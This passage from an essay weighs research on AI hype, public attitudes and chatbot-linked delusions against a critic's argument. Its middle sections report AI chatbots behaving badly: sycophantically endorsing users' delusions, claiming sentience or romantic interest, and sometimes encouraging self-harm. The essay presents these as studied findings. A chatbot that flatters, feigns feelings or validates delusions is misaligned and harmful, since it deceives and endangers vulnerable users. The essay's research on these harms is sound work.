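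In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 838 American adults and 582 AI researchers how likely it was that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by 2024. The median answer was 5 percent among the public and 1 percent among the researchers. For 2034, the medians were 30 and 25 percent, so the two groups were not far apart on this question.

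Colombatto and Fleming also found that people who used ChatGPT more often gave it higher scores. This suggests that using the program leads people to see a mind in it, although people already inclined to see one may enjoy talking to it more. They did not measure how much advertising participants had seen.

*Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI* (Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to isolating the effect of the sales pitch. The researchers told each of 310 people that a mental health chatbot had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives, then let them talk to it. Participants who believed that it cared found it more trustworthy and empathetic, though only the description differed. Some used a program modelled on ELIZA and others used one built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and the description had more effect with GPT-3. What people hear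 about a chatbot therefore affects how they see it, especially when the chatbot is good. However, the sessions were short, and believing that a program means well does not amount to believing that it is conscious.

In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) studied how such beliefs affect whether people take a model's advice. They had 410 participants rate a model's mental abilities and then decide whether to follow its advice. Participants who thought the model was intelligent followed its advice more, while those who credited it with feelings and experience followed it, if anything, less. Persuading people that chatbots aren't conscious might therefore do little to stop lawyers from relying on cases that a chatbot invented.

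### A public that isn't buying

The Pew survey Harper cites, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), covered 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts. It found that 56 percent of the experts and 17 percent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, while 35 percent of the public expected a negative one. Pew surveyed Americans again in June 2025 for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*. Half of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, and 10 percent were more excited than concerned, almost the same as before. Half also thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, and 5 percent thought it would make them better.

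If the hype was meant to persuade Americans that AI would be good for them, it has failed. This does little damage to Bender and Hanna's argument, because they define hype as also being aimed at investors and managers. They report that venture capital firms put $27.1 billion into AI and machine learning in the second quarter of 2024, nearly half of the firms' total investment. The failure is a bigger problem for Harper, whose argument depends on ordinary users having accepted the pitch. Pew's survey also counts against him, because the people who knew most about the technology were the most enthusiastic about it, though many of those experts earn their living from it.

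The distrust may have little to do with what people think a chatbot is. In The Atlantic's *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* (2026), Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, says that many Americans are "not convinced they're going to be the winners", and that they base this judgment on the past twenty years of technology.

### The customers

Transformer, which quotes Harper as an example of the left's refusal to take AI seriously, argues that the word "con" is hard to reconcile with AI's sales. The AI labs' revenues have grown five- to tenfold a year, and Transformer calls ChatGPT the most rapidly adopted consumer technology in history. It points out that this demand came from ordinary people.

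The critic Ed Zitron gives a partial answer in his June 2026 newsletter, which Voices of VR quotes. He writes that a $200 monthly subscription to Anthropic's service could buy $8,000 worth of use at the company's list prices. Revenue earned at that discount is little evidence of whether the business is sound. But customers look shrewd for taking the discount, and those who come back every month have had plenty of time to find out whether the service works.

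Transformer also mocks the idea that bosses are replacing workers with a machine that can't do the work. Bender and Hanna have the better argument here, because a manager can prefer a worse product if it is cheap. They say the tools are good enough for a company to cut a writer's job and then rehire the writer, at much lower pay, to fix the output.

Piper objects that hardly anyone who thinks AI is the biggest story of the age thinks so because Altman said it. In her experience, programmers, economists and analysts are impressed because they have watched it do things they knew to be hard, while journalists and sociologists are scornful. She is generalizing from people she knows, and programmers are also the people for whom these systems work best. Still, her account explains better than marketing does why a working programmer would change their mind. It does not explain why someone would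 think that a chatbot loves them, since skill at hard tasks is not evidence of love.

A lawyer and former schoolteacher wrote the harshest review of the book, in LLRX's *Book Review*. The reviewer praises its treatment of energy use and of the biases behind hype, but finds the negativity "relentless", and complains that Bender and Hanna use jokes such as "mathy maths" in place of analysis and blame chatbots for the old failures of credit scoring and facial recognition. The reviewer also notes that they attack the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick's hopes for AI in education without naming him, even though they boast of careful citation in the preface.

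LLRX goes too far when it accuses Emily Bender and Alex Hanna of claiming that AI is always worthless. They write that some "well scoped, well tested" uses of machine learning deserve their place, such as spell-checkers and software that shows radiologists which parts of a scan need a closer look. But they don't extend this to chatbots. When the podcaster Alex Kantrowitz, who doesn't speak French, told them that ChatGPT had helped him make the most of a short stay in Paris, they advised him, by LLRX's account, to read the French newspapers and ask Parisians.

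Bender and Hanna's mockery is deliberate, and they recommend "ridicule as praxis". Some of their arguments would hold however good the products become. New Scientist judged many of their points about social harm correct "regardless of whether you think these systems might be more powerful", in an extract on the page for *The AI Con* at DAIR, Hanna's institute.

Bender's lecture of February 2026, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, extends that argument. According to Voices of VR's summary, neuroscientists use and dispute the metaphor of the brain as a computer, and the industry has reversed it to advertise the computer as a brain. Bender quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who warned in 1985 that people who talk about machines in human terms also start to talk about humans in mechanical ones. Altman gave an example when he described artificial general intelligence as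 equivalent to "a median human that you could hire as a co-worker". Advertising for even a useful product can encourage employers to think of people that way, but the evidence in the summary consists of metaphors and quotations, not measurements of their effect on behaviour.

Bender's remedy is to change the vocabulary. In June 2026 she and Nanna Inie published a guide that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "probabilistic automation" and "hallucination" with "undesirable outputs". The second replacement is an improvement, because a chatbot that invents a court case isn't perceiving something that isn't there. Bender has also suggested replacing "AI" with "mathy maths" to show how silly a question sounds. Transformer tried this on one of her own examples, whether AI can help us make better decisions. The question is still sensible with the new words, and the answer is probably yes.

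## Harm from chatbot relationships, and whether knowledge protects people

Harper drew his cases of delusion from *People Are Losing Loved Ones to AI-Fueled Spiritual Fantasies* (Klee, 2025), a *Rolling Stone* article based on interviews with people whose partners had lost touch with reality while using ChatGPT. One teacher's partner first used it to organise his daily schedule. Within four or five weeks he was weeping over its messages, which addressed him as a "spiral starchild". He decided that he had made the program self-aware, then that it was God, and finally that he was God himself. A mechanic in Idaho had used ChatGPT to troubleshoot at work and translate Spanish. According to his wife, it told him that his questions had brought it to life, gave him the title "spark bearer" and gave him blueprints for a teleporter.

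These are mostly anonymous accounts by spouses, with little information about the person's state of mind beforehand, though one man volunteered that his wife, who was talking to angels through ChatGPT, had already been "pretty susceptible to some woo".

### How flattery could feed a delusion

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. It comes partly from post-training, because people who rate a model's answers tend to reward agreement. In spring 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and admitted its responses had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". Klee reports that before the withdrawal, one user showed how easily the model would endorse the statement "Today I realized I am a prophet."

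Repeated agreement from a chatbot could build a delusion, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a man puts the odds that he has discovered a new law of physics at 1 to 1,000, and assumes that a chatbot is twice as likely to endorse a true idea as a false one. If he treats each endorsement as independent evidence, each one doubles his odds, and after ten he thinks the discovery is slightly more likely than not. But if the chatbot endorses everything, its endorsements give him no information and his odds should not change. If somebody warns him about flattery and he multiplies his odds by 1.2 for each endorsement instead of doubling them, he still comes to think the discovery is more likely than not after 38 endorsements.

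Noticing that a chatbot always agrees, and disregarding its agreement, may not be enough to protect someone from false beliefs. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a user who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. They found that sycophancy could still make this user confident in something false. The effect persisted when they stopped the chatbot from making false claims, and also when they told the user that it might be sycophantic. The simulation leaves out the friends and second thoughts that real people have, but the result casts doubt on the idea that a warning is sufficient.

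In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. They used a language model to label the messages and checked a sample by hand. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5 percent of their messages. All 19 users wrote at some point as if the chatbot were sentient, and in 18 of the logs the chatbot claimed feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient. Chatbots were about four times as likely to present themselves this way shortly after a user expressed romantic interest.

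In all these cases, therefore, the users held a false belief about what the machine is, as Harper would expect. But whatever they had heard from chief executives, they were also getting the same false claims from the chatbot's own messages.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, studied who was influencing whom in conversations between users and chatbots. Users endorsed a delusion in 15.3 percent of their messages, and chatbots in 28.6 percent of theirs. The researchers fitted a statistical model in which each side's delusional messages affect the other's. When they removed the chatbot's influence on the user, the model fitted the logs much worse, which suggests that the chatbots were doing more than echoing users. All of these conversations went badly, though, so the study can't show how often the same flattery has no effect on a user.

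### What doctors and OpenAI have counted

In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. In notes from December 2022 to April 2026, they found 28 patients, or 0.013 percent, whose chatbot use had worsened a psychosis. They judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and brought on new symptoms in a previously healthy person in three. Although 17 of the 28 patients were having their first psychotic episode, 25 had a history of psychiatric medication. The total is probably too low, because a case appears only if the patient mentioned the chatbot and a clinician wrote it down.

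Fortune (2026) reported that researchers at Aarhus University in Denmark screened the records of nearly 54,000 patients with mental illness. According to Moore and colleagues, the researchers found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. One of the researchers, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, advises caution in Aarhus University's *New research* and calls chatbots risky for people with a severe mental illness such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder.

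OpenAI can examine conversations that doctors may never hear about. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07 percent of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Decoder calculated that this is about 560,000 people, based on 800 million weekly users. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15 percent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

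OpenAI warns that its detection system also flags people who are well. Suppose one user in 10,000 has a condition, and a detector catches 90 percent of those users but wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. Among a million users, it would correctly flag 90 people and wrongly flag about 1,000. The company's estimate also includes people whose illness has nothing to do with ChatGPT. For example, someone with psychosis may be using it only to find recipes.

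Bergson and colleagues' prevalence figure is the share of psychiatric patients whose notes, over more than three years, link a chatbot to worsening psychosis. They write that it "converges" with OpenAI's figure, but OpenAI's is the share of all users who show possible symptoms in a week.

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) covers 185 reports that are closer to Harper's cases. People sent them to the Human Line Project, a support group, about themselves or someone close to them. Clinicians judged that 102 described delusions, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. The most common theme, in 47 cases, was that the AI was conscious. Four reports described a death by suicide. Nobody verified the accounts, and the clinicians agreed only moderately on which ones described a delusion.

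When people gave a date for the start of the harm, it was mostly between April and September 2025. The update that made ChatGPT more flattering could explain this timing, but ChatGPT also began remembering information across chats that April, and its use was growing.

### Why the cases cannot settle the cause

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. A chatbot had backed up his delusions and contradicted medical advice, but he was also in a manic episode brought on by a drug. We can't tell from this case whether he would have been any better without the chatbot.

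Heavy chatbot use can also be a symptom of psychosis. A person developing psychosis may sleep less, avoid other people and talk to a chatbot all night. People have long had delusions involving the technology of their day. Moore and colleagues mention a 1919 account of a schizophrenic delusion about an "influencing machine" with invisible wires running to the patient's bed.

*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, therefore concludes that the evidence can suggest mechanisms but can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose that a user's existing vulnerability interacts with the model's sycophancy and errors. That fits the Vanderbilt records, where amplification was far more common than onset in a healthy person. Harper is right that some people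 come to harm in these relationships, but nobody knows how many of them would have stayed well without a chatbot.

### Friends, therapists and dates

Harper objects to AI friends because friendship takes reciprocity, and this objection applies even if nobody becomes ill. Friends are sometimes tired when we want to go out, or remember an argument differently than we do. Dealing with this is part of friendship, so an AI becomes less of a friend as a company fits it more closely to its user.

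The philosopher Valerie Tiberius reaches a similar conclusion in the University of Minnesota's *Has Being Human Fallen Out of Style?*. She defines an ideal friendship as a close, enjoyable relationship between people who care about each other for their own sake, and says that chatbots, at least for now, cannot care about us. Her objection would no longer apply if a machine came to care about us, but Harper's would if that machine still asked for nothing. But both describe friendship at its best, and someone who chats with a machine on a night shift may not be giving up a friend to do so.

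Moore and colleagues cite a survey in which 52 percent of American teenagers said they regularly used AI for companionship, so the practice is unlikely to appeal only to people with no human friends.

Whether chatbot companionship makes people lonelier is harder to establish. Companionship was the most common reason for chatbot use in the reports that Morrin and colleagues studied, and 56.8 percent of the reports described social isolation. Lonely people may turn to chatbots, or chatbots may replace some of their users' human company. Something else, such as depression or a move to a new town, may lead to both. Even a large survey linking companion use to loneliness couldn't distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would have to assign people at random to use a companion or go without, then compare their loneliness afterwards.

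Therapy should be judged by whether patients get better and whether it is safe, not by reciprocity, because patients aren't supposed to look after their therapists. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders used a generative AI chatbot and had significantly greater reductions in symptoms than people on a waiting list. Anyone who dismisses AI therapy has to take this evidence of benefit into account. But people on a waiting list know that they are not being helped yet, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the chatbot's therapy from the effects of attention and hope. It also can't show that the chatbot is as good as a human therapist.

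A trial of a therapy chatbot is also a poor guide to what a general-purpose one will do in a crisis. In the logs from the 19 users, 69 messages expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4 percent of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 percent. Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology, says in The Common Reader's *Artificial Intimacy* that the chatbots "optimized for empathy and engagement did the most harm" because they overlooked paranoia and disordered thinking.

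Harper's friendship argument applies less well to dating. Whitney Wolfe Herd, the founder of the dating app Bumble, imagined in 2024 that a user's AI "concierge" could date other people's concierges and then recommend three people to meet (Pringle, 2024, *Bumble's Whitney Wolfe Herd says your dating 'AI concierge' will soon date*). The user would skip a lot of small talk but still meet another person. Wolfe Herd also suggested that users could confide their insecurities to the concierge, which is much closer to the kind of relationship Harper objects to.

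### Whether understanding protects people

The teacher's account in *Rolling Stone* offers some support for Harper's remedy. She eventually convinced her partner that the GPT-4o update had a problem, and his more extreme comments subsided. But he had also switched to an earlier model, so the improvement may have come from the explanation, the switch or both.

Klee also interviewed Sem, a 45-year-old man with a history of mental health problems who used ChatGPT for coding. Sem knew that the program wasn't sentient by any established definition. A character with a name from Greek myth kept appearing in his chats, even after he deleted his history. He spent about three weeks puzzling over it and sometimes wondered whether he was in his right mind. Knowing that ChatGPT wasn't sentient did not protect him, although a better explanation of how its memory worked might have.

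Psychiatrists define a delusion partly by its resistance to contrary evidence, so an explanation is most likely to help before the belief becomes fixed.

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) provides the best evidence that ignorance matters. Across seven studies, the researchers generally found that people who knew less about AI wanted to use it more, although most people in four polls guessed the opposite. In one study, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test about AI, then rated how much they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (submitting its text as written). Ten more correct answers corresponded to a rating half a point lower.

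Tully and colleagues explain this by arguing that people who know little about AI are more likely to find it magical when it does something that seems to require a human trait, such as judging whether a joke is funny. But in the last study, people who knew more about AI were keener to use it for tasks that required no such trait. They also rated AI as more capable and feared it less, which fits the optimism of the experts in Pew's survey. Knowledge therefore seems to reduce enthusiasm mainly for AI in human roles, the ones that worry Harper. Tully and colleagues also suggest that marketers may benefit from targeting people with low AI literacy and emphasising how magical AI seems.

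But Tully and her co-authors measured what people already knew and did not teach them anything, so some other difference between people could explain the pattern. In one study, the link held after they accounted for general knowledge and readiness to adopt technology. Even so, the finding may not apply to chatbot relationships, because letting a chatbot write an essay is very different from falling in love with it.

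The priming experiment by Pataranutaporn and colleagues varied what people heard, and participants who believed that a chatbot had caring motives trusted it more. An honest description might therefore lower trust at the start. It is unclear whether that effect would last through months of flattery, and the people in Morrin and colleagues' reports had typically used chatbots for about a year.

### Changing the product instead

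A less sycophantic chatbot could help people who never learn how language models work. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had updated ChatGPT with help from more than 170 clinicians. The company estimated that the model's responses in difficult mental health conversations fell short of its standards 65 percent less often. Clinicians who compared answers found 39 percent fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o. OpenAI was assessing its own product, and the clinicians agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time, but the improvements are substantial if these figures are even roughly right.

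In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) built 677 conversation histories from the transcripts of 18 people who reported delusional spirals, and tested how current models behaved in them. The models still showed behaviours characteristic of the spirals.

Moore and colleagues recommend that general-purpose chatbots not misrepresent themselves as sentient or express romantic or platonic interest in users. This would achieve some of what Harper wants from education, because chatbots would stop teaching people the false belief. Companies might also lose some of their users' time. In the logs, conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, though people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to send or receive one.

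AI literacy may help more when the people around the user have it than when the user does. The teacher understood the faulty update before her partner did, and Østergaard wants clinicians to discuss chatbot use with their patients. For someone who is already delusional, a chatbot that stops agreeing seems more likely to help than a lesson on next-token prediction.

### Harper's case for calling it sin

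Neither remedy would fully answer Harper's objection in his June 2026 *Atlantic* essay, *There Is Already a Word for the Deep Moral Failures of AI*. He writes that he keeps coming back to the word "sin" when companies market "digital girlfriends to the heartsick and young" or robot companions to the lonely and old. He finds the word embarrassing but can't think of another one strong enough.

Harper accepts that the usual secular complaints about AI, such as environmental damage, surveillance and lost jobs, are arguably the most pressing. But he worries that a purely practical critique will be "morally and philosophically shallow". Even if somebody fixed the environmental damage, protected workers and kept AI out of war, he argues, the technology would still unsettle people's ideas of human dignity and threaten to hand the most interesting parts of life to machines.

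Harper takes the term "remainder humanism" from Leif Weatherby, a professor at New York University. It describes the habit of defining humanity by whatever machines can't do yet, which leaves less to defend as machines improve. Harper argues that Christians have an alternative because they believe God made humans in his own image. On that view, what robots can or cannot do is "in some sense irrelevant" to human worth.

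Harper's 2025 essay was itself partly remainder humanism. It began with what language models cannot do, blamed the harm on people who thought otherwise, and hoped that learning the truth would protect them. A machine that settles an eighty-year-old problem in mathematics weakens that argument but not his new one. The new argument also gives AI literacy a much smaller role, because a person could know exactly what a chatbot is, prefer it to human company, and still be an example of what Harper thinks has gone wrong. His view of friendship in 2025 already pointed in this direction.

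The new argument requires readers to accept that humans have "some kind of universal nature or essence" that needs protection from technology. Harper, who calls himself "a not especially observant Presbyterian", says they don't have to be religious. Many people deny that such an essence exists, and those who believe in one disagree about what it includes. Someone who thinks humans are toolmakers by nature could see a chatbot as an expression of that nature.

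If human worth doesn't depend on what machines can do, no chatbot can reduce it, so even readers who accept Harper's premise may wonder why they should be alarmed. Harper can reply that companies may still treat people in ways that their worth forbids, for instance by selling a digital girlfriend to a lonely teenager. In that case, the wrong lies in the sale. *AI Is Not the Sin. It Is What Sin Optimizes Through* (2026), a blog post written in response, makes this point and blames capital for using AI to profit from loneliness. Harper's own examples fit that reading, because the wrongdoers in them are companies and a billionaire. People can condemn such a sale as exploitation without agreeing on a theory of human nature, although Harper considers similar practical objections too shallow.
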